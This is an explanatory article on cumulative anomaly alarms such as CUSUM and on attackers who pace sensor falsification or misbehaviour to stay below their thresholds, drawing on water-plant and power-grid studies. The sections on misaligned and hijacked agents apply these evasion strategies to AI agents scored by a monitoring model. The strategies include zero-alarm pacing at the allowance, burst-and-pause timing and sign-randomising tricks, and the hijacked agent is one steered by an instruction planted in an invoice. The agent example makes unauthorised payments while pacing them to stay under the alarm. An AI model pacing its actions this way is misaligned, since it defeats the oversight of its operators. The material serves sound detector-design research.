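# Attackers who pace misbehaviour below cumulative alarm thresholds, and how much harm they can do undetected

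## How cumulative alarms work and what pacing means

A cumulative alarm is a monitoring rule that adds up weak evidence over many steps and fires when the total passes a set threshold. Factories have used such rules since the 1950s to catch machines drifting out of adjustment. Engineers now apply them to sensor readings from power grids and water plants, and researchers have begun to apply the same mathematics to AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as opening files, running commands and sending messages.

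Cumulative alarm rules came from quality control, where the fault is a worn tool or a bad batch of material and nobody is trying to hide it. An attacker who knows how the alarm calculates its total can hide misbehaviour by keeping each step small, or by spacing the steps far apart, so that the total reaches the limit very late or never. This is called pacing, and the practical question is how much harm a paced attacker can do before anyone notices.

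### One score at a time

Every cumulative alarm starts with a monitor that scores each step, which may be a sensor reading or an AI agent's action. More suspicious steps get higher scores. In a physical plant, the score usually comes from the residual, the difference between a sensor reading and what a model of the plant predicts. For an agent, it might be a second AI model's rating of how odd the action looks, given the task.

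A stateless alarm compares the current score with a fixed limit and uses nothing else. Walter Shewhart's control chart, one of the earliest tools of industrial quality control, works this way. It is very good at detecting glaring faults. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that no rule with the same rate of false alarms is more likely to catch a change at the step where it begins.

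A stateless alarm is slow to catch weak, persistent misbehaviour. Suppose scores normally follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is 3.07, so that a false alarm comes about once in 930 steps. If misbehaviour raises the average score to 1, only about one score in 52 exceeds the limit, and the alarm takes 52 steps on average. If it raises the average to only 0.5, the alarm takes nearly 200 steps. Fifty scores in a row that average 1 instead of 0 are overwhelming evidence when added up, but a stateless alarm judges each score separately.

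### Window, k-of-n and CUSUM alarms

A stateful alarm combines the current score with earlier ones. The simplest is the window alarm, which fires when the sum of the scores in the last w steps passes a limit. Each score counts in full for w steps and then drops out.

A k-of-n alarm first marks each step as flagged or not flagged based on its score, and fires when at least k of the last n steps are flagged. The rule is easy to explain to an operator, but it ignores how far above or below the flagging level each score was.

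CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, has no fixed window. It keeps one number, S, which starts at zero. At each step

S becomes max(0, S + score − κ),

and the alarm fires when S passes the threshold h. The designer sets the allowance κ above the average normal score, so S tends to sink while nothing is wrong. Here are seven scores with κ = 1 and h = 4:

| Step | Score | Score − κ | S after the step |
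|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 (reset from −0.6) |
| 2 | 1.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 (reset from −0.2) |
| 4 | 1.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | +1.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | +0.9 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 4.3, alarm |

No single score reaches 3, so a stateless alarm with its limit at 3 would have stayed silent throughout.

The reset at zero matters more than it may seem to. Without it, a thousand quiet steps at −0.6 each would leave the total at −600, and an attacker could then misbehave for a very long time before the sum even got back to zero. With it, good behaviour earns no credit. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, reach the same rule from another direction: S is the height of the plain running sum above its own lowest point so far, and that lowest point is roughly where the misbehaviour began. (A stream of scores sitting exactly at κ leaves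 S where it is, which already hints at what pacing can do.)

### The ideal score, and where CUSUM came from

So far the score could be any number that rises with suspicion. If the designer knows how often each observation turns up in normal operation and how often under misbehaviour, there is a best choice, the log-likelihood ratio. It is the logarithm of the probability of the observation under misbehaviour divided by its probability in normal operation:

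score(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

with f₀ the normal distribution of observations and f₁ the misbehaving one.

Suppose an honest agent opens a certain password file in 1 of every 100 actions and a misbehaving one in 5 of every 100 (invented numbers). An action that opens the file scores log 5, about 1.61. Any other action scores log(0.95/0.99), about −0.04. On average, the honest agent scores −0.025 per action and the misbehaving agent +0.041. For any two different distributions, the average score is negative before the change and positive after it, so the sum drifts down and then up, and κ can be zero. The positive average, here 0.041, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of f₁ from f₀, which is the average evidence per observation that separates the two.

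For bell-curve scores whose average rises from 0 to δ, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(x − δ/2). Running CUSUM on the raw scores with κ = δ/2 is therefore equivalent to running it on the log-likelihood ratios, once the designer rescales h. The allowance κ is halfway between the normal average and the misbehaving one, so it depends on a guess about how large the misbehaviour will be. If the real increase is less than half of that guess, S tends to fall even during an attack.

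CUSUM is based on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test is used to decide which of two hypotheses, f₀ or f₁, has held from the start. It adds up log-likelihood ratios one observation at a time and stops as soon as the sum leaves an interval, accepting f₁ if the sum crosses the upper end and f₀ if it crosses the lower. Where the ends are set determines how often each verdict is wrong. The test's advantage is that it needs fewer observations when the evidence is clear.

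A monitor has a different problem, because misbehaviour can begin at any step, even after a long stretch of normal operation. E. S. Page's 1954 rule, the CUSUM rule above, in effect restarts Wald's test every time the sum falls to zero, so a verdict of "normal" is never final. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run and worked well. The proofs that it was optimal came later.

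### False alarms against delay

Two numbers describe how well such an alarm performs. The average time between false alarms, γ, is the expected number of steps to an alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection delay is the expected number of steps from the start of misbehaviour to the alarm. Raising the threshold h increases both.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a run in which the average score moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a change too faint to see in a plot of the raw scores. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 fires 60 steps after the change. A threshold of 1 would be quicker, but in the same run it raises a false alarm at step 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a run with the same shift and a different cumulative rule, in which the alarm takes around 500 steps. Both figures come from single random runs, so they are not averages.

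What is the best possible delay for a given γ? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, made the question precise by taking the worst case, over every moment at which the change might begin and every history that might have come before it. He showed that Page's rule is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its delay approaches the best achievable as γ grows. That delay is approximately

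log γ / D(f₁‖f₀),

where D(f₁‖f₀) is the KL divergence. The reasoning behind the formula is short. With log-likelihood ratios as scores, false alarms become exponentially rarer as h rises, so a threshold of about log γ is enough. After the change S climbs by the KL divergence per step on average, and dividing the height by the speed gives the time.

In the password-file example, with γ at 10,000 actions, the formula gives a delay of 9.2/0.041, or about 223 actions, of which about 11 open the file. The main attraction of cumulative alarms is that making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises this delay only to about 335 actions. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that the optimality of Page's rule holds exactly, not just asymptotically. When f₀ and f₁ are known and the observations are independent, no rule with the same γ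 has a smaller worst-case delay.

On the bell-curve scores from before, CUSUM with κ = 0.5 and h = 5 has about the same γ as the stateless alarm, roughly 930, but it catches a lift of 1 in about 10 steps instead of 52. (Lorden's formula gives 14 here because it is less accurate when γ is modest.) For a lift of 4, the stateless alarm is faster, needing barely more than one step while CUSUM needs two.

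Lorden's worst case already covers an attacker who chooses when to start. The formula holds for the worst starting moment for the defender, when S is at zero, so an attacker who watches S and waits for a good time to begin gains nothing beyond what the formula allows. But the theory also assumes that, once the misbehaviour starts, it stays the same size, continues without a pause and does not respond to the alarm. That is true of a worn tool but may not be true of an attacker. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that an attacker who chooses the size of the change to suit γ can make the delay grow in proportion to γ.

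### An attacker who adapts to the alarm

An adaptive attacker adjusts its behaviour to the alarm, and how well it can do so depends on what it knows and what it controls. It may know only which kind of rule is running, or it may also know the settings, κ and h, or the γ that the defender has promised to keep. At most, it can follow the current value of S, so it knows at every step how much room is left below the threshold. It controls the size of each step, the timing, and perhaps which sensors or actions carry the misbehaviour.

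The standard example in control systems is false data injection. In a power grid, an estimator infers the grid's physical state by combining meter readings with a model's prediction, and operators or software act on the estimate. The attacker adds chosen errors to some of the readings by tampering with the meters, the communication lines or the control centre. This makes the estimate wrong, and the controller causes the damage by responding to it as it normally would. False readings tend to differ from the model's prediction, and the alarm monitors this difference, called the residual.

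Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, studied such attackers against CUSUM. They cite the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power system as evidence that intruders can watch a grid for long periods unnoticed. But they doubt that an attacker could follow S in their detector, because computing it takes every measurement across the grid at every moment. The measurements are also noisy, so the attacker controls S only on average.

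Pacing can take two forms. An intermittent attack alternates bursts of misbehaviour with pauses that let the alarm's running total, S, fall. A persistent attack continues without pauses, at a level where S does not rise on average. If the scores are normally distributed with independent noise, that level is half the increase in average score that the designer assumed an attack would cause.

Kurt and colleagues call both forms stealthy, which can mean either that the attack never triggers the alarm or that it keeps alarms as rare as ordinary false alarms. The half-size attack does neither against the CUSUM alarm above. With a lift of 0.5 and κ = 0.5, S has no drift, but chance fluctuations carry it past h = 5 after about 38 steps. That is slower than the 10 steps for the full lift, but much faster than the 930 steps between false alarms. A higher threshold helps this attacker somewhat because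 the delay grows roughly with the square of h, but γ grows exponentially. Noise helps the defender here, and an attacker who could overwrite the readings after the noise has entered would be much harder to catch.

As a remedy, Kurt and colleagues run three alarms side by side. CUSUM is meant for sustained attacks of the expected size, a stateless alarm for bursts, and a sliding-window test for small persistent deviations. The window test checks whether recent residuals still follow their usual distribution and assumes nothing about the form of the attack. The system raises an alarm if any of the three does. The combination therefore gives false alarms more often than each part alone, so all the thresholds have to be raised.

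The defender's loss is the undetected harm, meaning the total damage done before an alarm, or over a fixed period in which no alarm comes. The delay before an alarm does not measure this loss by itself, because an attacker who does half as much damage per step and lasts twice as long does the same total damage.

### Misaligned and hijacked agents

With an AI agent, it is less obvious who the attacker is. A misaligned agent came out of training with goals that differ from those of the people it works for. A hijacked agent may have good goals but follow outside text, such as instructions that someone hid in a web page or email it reads during its task. If a bookkeeping agent sends small payments to an account it should not pay, training may have given it a goal that the payments serve, or an invoice it opened may have contained an instruction to pay. The payments, and the scores a monitor gives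 them, could be identical in both cases.

Hijacked and misaligned agents fit change-detection theory differently. Hijacking begins at a particular step, when the agent reads the attacker's text, which matches the theory's assumption that behaviour is normal until some point and then changes. The attacker has usually written the text in advance and cannot see the monitor's scores. A misaligned agent may have been misbehaving since its first action, which leaves the monitor no period of normal behaviour to learn from. It can also use whatever it knows about the monitor when choosing each action.

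## One stream of scores under four alarm rules

How much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm depends on how the alarm combines its scores. To compare the rules, we use one numerical example. Normal scores again follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can set the recorded score at every step to any number.

Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, describe how an attacker on a plant's sensor channel could get this much power. The attacker first listens without interfering until it can estimate the plant's state accurately. It then adds a signal to each reading that cancels the residual the reading would have produced, including the noise, and substitutes a residual the attacker has chosen. If the attacker leaves the noise in, even a constant lift of 0.25 sets off CUSUM with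 κ = 0.5 and h = 5 after 142 steps on average, according to a table from SAS, a statistics software company.

Suppose also that the harm done at each step equals the score, and that harm adds up, as stolen money does. (Physical plants are less tidy. In a stable plant the effect of an old false reading fades, while in an unstable one, as Anand and colleagues note, the error grows without limit under any attack signal.)

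### The most that CUSUM lets through

Write x for the score at a step. CUSUM replaces S with max(0, S + x − κ), which is never less than S + x − κ. So at every step

x ≤ κ + (new S − old S).

Now add this up over n steps. Each intermediate value of S appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and only the last and the first remain. The last is at most h if no alarm has fired, and the first is at least zero. Therefore

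total score over n steps ≤ h + nκ.

The attacker can reach this limit exactly. Starting from S = 0, it records h + κ in the first step, which raises S to h, and then κ in every later step, which keeps S there. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) calls this pattern a zero-alarm attack and uses it to measure the worst an attacker can do without raising an alarm. Spreading the extra h evenly over all n steps, at κ + h/n per step, gives the same total.

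With κ = 0.5 and h = 5, the attacker can score 0.5 per step plus a burst of 5, or 55 over 100 steps. The derivation works from any starting point, so no stretch of m steps can total more than 5 + 0.5m.

### The four rules at the same false-alarm rate

Any rule can be made to look good by letting it raise false alarms all day. For this reason *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) sets CUSUM and a stateless alarm to the same false-alarm rate before comparing the damage that silent attacks do. For CUSUM on bell-curve scores, Anand and colleagues use an approximation by the statistician Siegmund:

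γ ≈ (e^(2G) − 1 − 2G) / (2κ²), where G = κ(h + 1.166).

With κ = 0.5 and h = 5, G is 3.083 and e^(2G) is about 476, so γ is 469/0.5, or 938 steps. The SAS table gives 931. The other three rules should therefore also raise a false alarm about once every 940 steps.

The earlier stateless limit of 3.07 already fits, since a normal score exceeds it with a probability of about 1/940. An attacker can score 3.07 at every step indefinitely without triggering the alarm.

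The windows of an ordinary window alarm overlap, which makes its false-alarm rate awkward to calculate, so this example uses separate blocks of ten steps. Each of the 94 blocks in 940 steps should raise a false alarm with probability 1/94, or 1.06%. The sum of ten normal scores has a standard deviation of √10, about 3.16, and a normal variable is more than 2.30 standard deviations above its mean 1.06% of the time. The limit is therefore 2.30 × 3.16 = 7.28 per block, which allows an average of 0.73 a step.

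The 3-of-10 rule also uses separate blocks, and its flagging level must be set so that three or more of ten normal scores are flagged in 1.06% of blocks. If each score has a 4.86% chance of being flagged, 60.8% of blocks have no flags, 31.0% have one and 7.1% have two, which leaves about 1.06% with three or more. A 4.86% chance corresponds to a flagging level of 1.66. In each block, the attacker can record 1.66 eight times without a flag, and the other two scores can be any size because two flags don't raise the alarm.

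| Rule | Setting | Most over 10 steps | Most over 100 steps | Most over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | κ = 0.5, h = 5 | 10 | 55 | 505 |
| Ten-step block sums | limit 7.28 | 7.3 | 73 | 728 |
| Stateless | limit 3.07 | 31 | 307 | 3,070 |
| 3-of-10 blocks | flag above 1.66 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Block sums let through less than CUSUM in attacks of up to about 20 steps and more in longer ones. But the attacker can exploit the edges of the blocks by recording 7.28 in the last step of one block and 7.28 in the first step of the next. That is nearly 15 in two steps, where CUSUM would allow 6. If the attacker can also record negative scores, a −50 early in a block makes room for a 57 later in it, whereas CUSUM prevents this by resetting at zero.

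CUSUM also has an advantage if the operator wants fewer false alarms. Making them a hundred times rarer raises the stateless limit from 3.07 to 4.25 and the amount the block sums let through from 0.73 to 1.17 a step. In CUSUM only h has to change, from 5 to about 9.6, which gives the attacker a bigger one-time burst but still 0.5 a step afterwards.

Over a long attack, the attacker's total depends mainly on κ. At the same false-alarm rate, lowering κ from 0.5 to 0.25 requires an h of about 8.5. This cuts the total over 1,000 steps from 505 to about 258, and a real lift of 1 with the noise left in takes about 12 steps to detect instead of 10, which looks like a good trade. With κ = 0, h must be about 29.5, and the attacker can get at most 29.5 in total, however long the attack lasts. But a lift of 1 then takes about 30 steps to detect, and the alarm becomes more sensitive to errors in the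 model of normal behaviour. If normal scores really average 0.1 instead of 0, false alarms come about every 260 steps with κ = 0, compared with 415 for κ = 0.5.

### How often and how much

The 3-of-10 rule does badly in the table because a score of 1.7 and a score of 1,700 both count as one flag. The rule limits how often the attacker can take a large step, but not how large the step is. A rule that sums the scores limits their total, so a large step leaves the attacker less room for other steps.

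The simplest fix is to add a stateless alarm. If it caps every score at 3.07, the scores in a block that raises no alarm can total at most 8 × 1.66 + 2 × 3.07 = 19.4, or 1.9 a step. That is still almost four times CUSUM's long-run figure, and in practice both limits would have to be raised to keep false alarms as rare as before.

Counting is enough when every bad step does about the same damage. If the worry is an agent opening files it should not open, the number of openings measures the total harm.

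### Bursts and pauses

The zero-alarm attack holds S just below the threshold. An intermittent, or on-and-off, attacker lets S fall back between bursts instead, and Kurt and colleagues derive a condition for doing this with noisy readings. The attacker picks a ceiling h′ below h and tries to keep the average of S under it. With log-likelihood ratios as scores, S climbs during a burst by D(f₁‖f₀) a step on average and falls during a pause by D(f₀‖f₁), so

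burst length ≤ h′ / D(f₁‖f₀) and pause length > h′ / D(f₀‖f₁).

For bell-curve scores with a lift of 1, both divergences are 0.5. A ceiling of 4 then allows bursts of up to eight steps, separated by pauses of more than eight steps. Whatever the ceiling, the fraction of time the attacker is active must stay below D(f₀‖f₁) / (D(f₁‖f₀) + D(f₀‖f₁)). This limit is half for the bell curve and about 37% in the earlier example of the agent and the password file.

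An attacker who meets the condition can still trigger the alarm. Because S cannot fall below zero, some random dips are cut short while random rises count in full, so the true average of S is higher than the calculated value. Kurt and colleagues therefore call the condition necessary, and a careful attacker would leave a wide margin between h′ and h.

Pausing does not raise the total either. An attacker who sets the scores exactly can record 5.5, wait ten steps at 0 while S drains, and record 5.5 again. This averages 0.5 a step, the same as pacing at κ. Bursts do more harm than steady pacing when harm grows faster than the score. If harm were the square of the score, steady pacing would do 0.25 a step and the bursts 2.75, eleven times as much. A stateless alarm at 3.07 would limit the bursts to about 1.5 a step.

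Kurt and colleagues tested their three-alarm combination in simulations of a small power grid with 23 meters. One attacker was active for one step in every four, and an attack counted as missed if 50 steps passed without an alarm. The combination missed about as many attacks as CUSUM alone when low thresholds made false alarms common, but far fewer when false alarms had to be rare. Against very small, persistent false readings, with false alarms about 15,000 steps apart, it cut the average detection delay from 48 steps to 39. Against ordinary attacks, it was slightly slower than CUSUM alone.

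Their grid detector has a further defence that the simple recursion lacks. It compares two estimates of the grid's state, one of which assumes that no attack has happened. A burst corrupts that estimate, which stays wrong for a while after the burst ends, so S may keep rising into the pause. An attacker would have to simulate the whole grid in advance to time the bursts and pauses.

### Looking for patterns in small scores

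An attacker who scores exactly 0.5 at every step triggers none of the four rules, but normal operation does not produce such a stream. The sliding-window test that Kurt and colleagues use would detect it. The test splits the possible scores into five ranges, each equally likely in normal operation, and counts how many of the last 80 scores fall in each range, where 16 are expected. It squares each count's difference from 16, divides by 16, adds the five results and raises an alarm at about 25. If the counts start out even and every new score lands in the same range, the sum passes 25 after 23 steps.

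*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) proposes a simpler test, CUSIGN, which uses only whether each score is above or below the normal median. One counter goes up by 1 for each score above the median and down by 1 for each score below it, but never below zero. A second counter does the reverse. When a counter reaches a small limit, it registers a hit and resets to zero. In normal operation, scores fall above or below the median like coin tosses, and with a limit of 2, each counter registers a hit about once in six steps. CUSIGN keeps a running estimate of the hit rate and raises an alarm if it moves too far from one in six in either direction.

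In the simulations, the permitted band runs from 0.099 to 0.235. A constant score of 0.5 produces a hit every second step, and the estimate leaves the band after about 23 steps. An attacker who alternates strictly between high and low scores produces no hits, and the estimate falls below the band after about 52 steps.

Bonczek and Bezzo tested CUSIGN on a simulated ground vehicle driving around a square while an attacker falsified its speed sensor. They tried one constant attack and one that alternated in sign. CUSIGN detected both, but neither changed the alarm rate of a CUSUM running on the same data. However, the CUSUM was set to fire on 15% of normal steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about a CUSUM with rare false alarms.

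A sign test ignores the size of the scores, as Bonczek and Bezzo acknowledge, so it needs a magnitude alarm beside it. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) identifies the strongest attack that raises no alarm under both tests. The attacker keeps scores at the magnitude limit as often as the sign test allows, and keeps the rest close to zero with the opposite sign. On the stream above, the scores would be 3.07 on about half the steps and slightly below 0 on the others. Adding the sign test to the stateless alarm therefore halves the average score the attacker can sustain, to about 1.5 a step.

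It does much less for CUSUM. Suppose the attacker, with S at h, tosses a coin at each step. On tails it records a score just below 0, and S falls by 0.5. On heads it records whatever score takes S back up to h. The signs are now random, and the total still comes to about 0.5 a step. It falls short of that only when S reaches zero, which takes more than ten tails in a row. The window test catches this attacker, since about 40 of the last 80 scores lie just below zero, where 16 would be expected. To get past both tests, the attacker would have to distribute its scores much like normal ones, which pulls their average back towards 0.

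## A water-treatment plant with a known alarm threshold

In the example above, one unit of score did one unit of harm. In a water plant, the harm is an overflowing tank or acid in the pipes, and how much an undetected attack can do depends on the plant as well as the alarm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues measured this harm on real equipment in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016).

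Their testbed, SWaT, is a room-sized, six-stage water-treatment plant in Singapore. Raw water enters a storage tank, and pumps add chemicals to pretreat it. Fine membranes then filter out solids, ultraviolet light and sodium bisulphite destroy the remaining chlorine, and reverse osmosis removes inorganic impurities. The last stage stores the clean water. Six programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that run industrial machinery, operate the plant, and six more serve as spares.

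The score at each step is the absolute value of the residual. Urbina and colleagues ran a stateless alarm and CUSUM on these scores. Most of the earlier studies they surveyed had used stateless alarms.

### Why a perfect detection rate proves little

They began with the pretreatment stage, which keeps the water close to neutral. A PLC starts a pump that adds hydrochloric acid when the sensor reads above pH 7.05, and stops it below 6.95. The acid takes time to act, so the pH swings widely even in normal operation. Water below pH 5 damages the membranes, pipes and sensor probes.

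The researchers set both alarms to a false-alarm probability of 1% and attacked this stage in two ways. When they faked a high pH reading to keep the pump running, both alarms fired. When they made the pump ignore the command to stop but report that it had stopped, only CUSUM fired. CUSUM also caught several random attacks, which gave it a detection rate of 100%.

But none of these attacks took the alarm into account. The researchers therefore assumed a stronger attacker, who controls a sensor or an actuator (a device such as a pump or valve that carries out commands) and knows the model, the test and the threshold. This attacker designs every attack so that the alarm does not go off, and designs a new attack if the operator lowers the threshold.

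Researchers usually compare detectors with an ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold changes. To draw the curve, they replay the same attacks at every threshold. An attacker who adapts changes the attack to stay below each threshold, so the alarm catches none of them. The curve is then flat at zero for good and bad detectors alike.

### Deviation against time between false alarms

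Detectors still differ in how much harm they let undetected attacks do. Urbina and colleagues propose plotting the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms, which is γ in minutes or seconds instead of steps. One detector is better than another if, for the same γ, undetected attacks can cause only a smaller deviation. The deviation can be in pH, water level or any other variable that matters for safety, and a designer can replace it with another measure of damage, such as spoiled product.

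They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because a rate doesn't show how often the alarm makes a decision. At one decision a second, even a rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

To estimate the worst case, they use a greedy attack, which takes the largest deviation available at every step. Against CUSUM it becomes the zero-alarm attack described earlier, since the next score keeps the alarm silent only if

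score ≤ h + κ − S.

Once the first step has raised S to h, the attacker can add only κ at each later step.

Even a constant error of κ per step can do growing damage. If the model predicts each reading from the last reported one, a false reading that passes the check becomes the starting point for the next prediction. The errors add up, but each residual contains only the newest one.

### The water tank

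The next target was a tank in another stage. Its level should change by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the tank's base, so the model is very accurate. The PLC closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. If the gap has grown to 0.3 m by the time the reported level reaches 0.8 m, the real level is already at the overflow point.

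Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, and counted false alarms over eight hours of normal operation. With the stateless alarm, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. With the CUSUM alarm, the tank spilled only if the threshold was large. A CUSUM threshold that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented spills. The researchers considered that rate tolerable, although it means eight or nine false alarms a day from one tank.

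The average of 170 minutes between false alarms is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about three false alarms in eight hours, and if they occur at random, a count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from 55 minutes to 13 hours.

The size of the attacks is also unclear, because the paper gives κ as 0.002 without a unit. If that means 2 mm per one-second reading, and each prediction starts from the last reported level, a greedy attack could build up the 0.3 m gap in two and a half minutes. That is hard to reconcile with 40-minute attacks that failed to overflow the tank. Either the unit is different or the attacks were weaker than the greedy formula allows. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for CUSUM's advantage over a stateless alarm in limiting harm than for the safety of a particular threshold.

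### What a better model is worth

The pH stage is harder to predict than the tank because its response is strongly nonlinear. Urbina and colleagues modelled it with a linear model of order 20 and two nonlinear models of orders 50 and 100, where a higher order means a more detailed model. Better predictions leave smaller residuals in normal operation, so the operator can lower κ and h without more false alarms.

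The researchers ran ten greedy attacks, each about four minutes long. An undetected attacker would need over five minutes to push the pH below 5 under the most detailed model, and less than three under the other two. The paper is inconsistent about one of those two, the order-50 model, because in another test the pH stayed above 5 for four minutes under that model. All of these comparisons used settings that produced false alarms every few minutes or more often, which would be unusable in a working plant.

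No model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely. A better model slows the attacker down, which helps only if someone takes an independent measurement, such as a hand-held pH test, before the damage is done.

### Traffic from a working utility

The researchers also recorded more than 200 GB of network traffic at a large American water utility with over 100 PLCs. Of the signals they extracted, 91.5% never changed, 5.3% switched between a few values and 3.2% varied continuously. They modelled the continuous signals by predicting each value from the signal's recent values, then calculated how far an undetected ten-minute attack could push these signals.

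When both alarms had the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the stateless alarm. As expected, raising h made little difference once S had reached it.

Many signals in a plant move together. Urbina and colleagues found 4,310 pairs with statistically significant correlations and picked one pair with a correlation of 0.9996. A model that used both signals reduced the largest undetected deviation under either alarm, but this assumes that the attacker controls only one of them.

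Recorded traffic gives the most realistic false-alarm figures because it contains the noise and irregularities of a plant in use. It is the weakest source on harm, since researchers cannot attack a utility to see what happens. They can attack a real process on a testbed, but a testbed is smaller than a working plant and they have to avoid breaking the equipment. For example, a hidden attack on SWaT's pumps would have required switching them on and off quickly enough to damage them. Researchers can simulate any attack, but the false-alarm figures from simulation are the least reliable because the noise comes from the researchers' own assumptions.

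### How the controller limits the attacker

Urbina and colleagues studied attacks on actuators by simulating the control of a power grid's frequency, which should stay at 60 Hz. The attacker changes the commands that reach the equipment. The alarm's model still uses the commands the controller sent, so the alarm can detect the attack only through its effect on the frequency. The simulated attacker also knows exactly how much electricity consumers will use at the next step, which no real attacker could know.

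CUSUM did better here too, except at settings that produced a false alarm every two or three seconds. The choice of model mattered even more. A model that used the control commands as well as the readings allowed roughly a tenth of the deviation allowed by one that used only past readings.

The most surprising result was that the type of controller determined whether an undetected attack could have a lasting effect. An undetected attacker could hold the frequency far from 60 Hz indefinitely against a proportional (P) controller, which corrects in proportion to the current error. A proportional-integral (PI) controller also adds up past errors, so its correction grows for as long as the deviation lasts. The alarm's model includes this growing correction and predicts that the frequency will return to normal. The attacker has to let that happen to keep the residual small, so the attack shrinks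 to nothing.

The grid's frequency can still deviate widely before the PI controller corrects it, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can irreparably damage generators. PI control also doesn't help against false sensor readings, which did the same long-term harm under both controllers. Operators can't simply install PI control in every generator, because several PI controllers working in parallel can make the grid unstable.

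An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator escapes all of these limits, because they can report exactly the readings that the model predicts while putting the plant in any state they want. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) simulates such an attacker at a plant that adds fluoride to drinking water. The attacker changes the fluoride dose and subtracts the expected effect from the sensor readings. If the attacker's model of the plant is perfect, this hides the effect completely, while a 5% error in that model leaves about 5% of the effect visible.

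### When timing matters more than the total

Other attacks can sometimes do more harm than the greedy one. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos used numerical optimisation to plan whole attacks in advance on a simulated mass attached to a spring. They assumed no measurement noise, which let them set κ to zero, and they set h to 10. An attack's residuals could therefore total no more than 10, however long it lasted.

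The harm still increased with the length of the attack, up to the longest one tested, 27.5 seconds. The false readings made the controller push the mass in time with its natural swing, so small pushes built up into a large movement. In a plant that can resonate like this, limiting the total score does not by itself limit the harm to the same degree.

A stateless alarm alongside CUSUM would have caught only one of the attack's two versions. In that version, the false readings could make the controller command more force than the actuator could deliver. It did the most harm, but it produced a few large residuals, and a stateless limit of 1 would have caught it after 2.3 seconds. The other version kept the controller's commands within the actuator's range. Its residuals were about ten times smaller, and the same stateless alarm would have missed it.

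### Attacks that set off the usual number of alarms

The attacks described so far never set off the alarm. In *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2023) studied what they call multi-alarm attacks, in which the attacker sets off alarms about as often as ordinary noise does. The name refers to the number of times the single CUSUM fires.

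Such attacks matter when false alarms are frequent, and the two researchers show that an operator might accept frequent false alarms to limit the deviation an attacker can cause. They define an alarm's transparency as the largest deviation an attacker can cause with the alarm in place, as a percentage of the largest deviation without it, so at 100% the alarm makes no difference. On another simulated spring, with attacks as long as the average time between false alarms, transparency was above 20% when false alarms came more than 7.5 seconds apart. Reducing transparency to 10% required false alarms less than three seconds apart.

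Operators can't investigate an alarm every three seconds, so Gualandi and Papadopoulos add a second monitor that counts CUSUM's alarms and alerts the operator if the number is unusual. In their example, CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 30 samples, and the second monitor accepts 10 to 12 alarms in a stretch of 330 samples. An attacker who never triggers CUSUM during that stretch is now easy to catch, because the alarm count is zero.

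The multi-alarm attack set off ten alarms and passed this check. It moved the mass by 15.45, about 7% more than the silent attack's 14.4. The attacker gains because CUSUM resets to zero after an alarm and discards the excess above the threshold. Each tolerated alarm lets one oversized score through, and the attacker can then build the sum up to h again. The optimisation spaced the opportunities for an alarm evenly instead of searching for the best times, so the worst case may be higher.

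However, the second monitor's range of 10 to 12 is very narrow. If ordinary false alarms come at roughly random times, more than half of normal stretches would fall outside that range, and the second monitor would raise a false alarm each time. A realistic range would be wider and would give the attacker more freedom.

The attacker also needs to know less when some alarms are tolerated. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) points out that an attacker must know κ, h and the previous value of S to stay at the threshold without raising an alarm. The operator's equipment does not normally send S over the network, so *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures* (2019) gives the attacker two estimators, one for the plant's state and one for the detector's. In the multi-alarm setting, an attacker who guesses the initial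 S wrongly risks only one extra alarm.

### Later tests on water systems

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, come closest to repeating the comparison between stateless and stateful alarms. They simulated sensor attacks on two standard model water networks. The stateless alarm again allowed larger false readings of pump flow than CUSUM. But their stateless alarm combined all the sensors into one score, while CUSUM monitored each sensor separately, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from CUSUM's memory.

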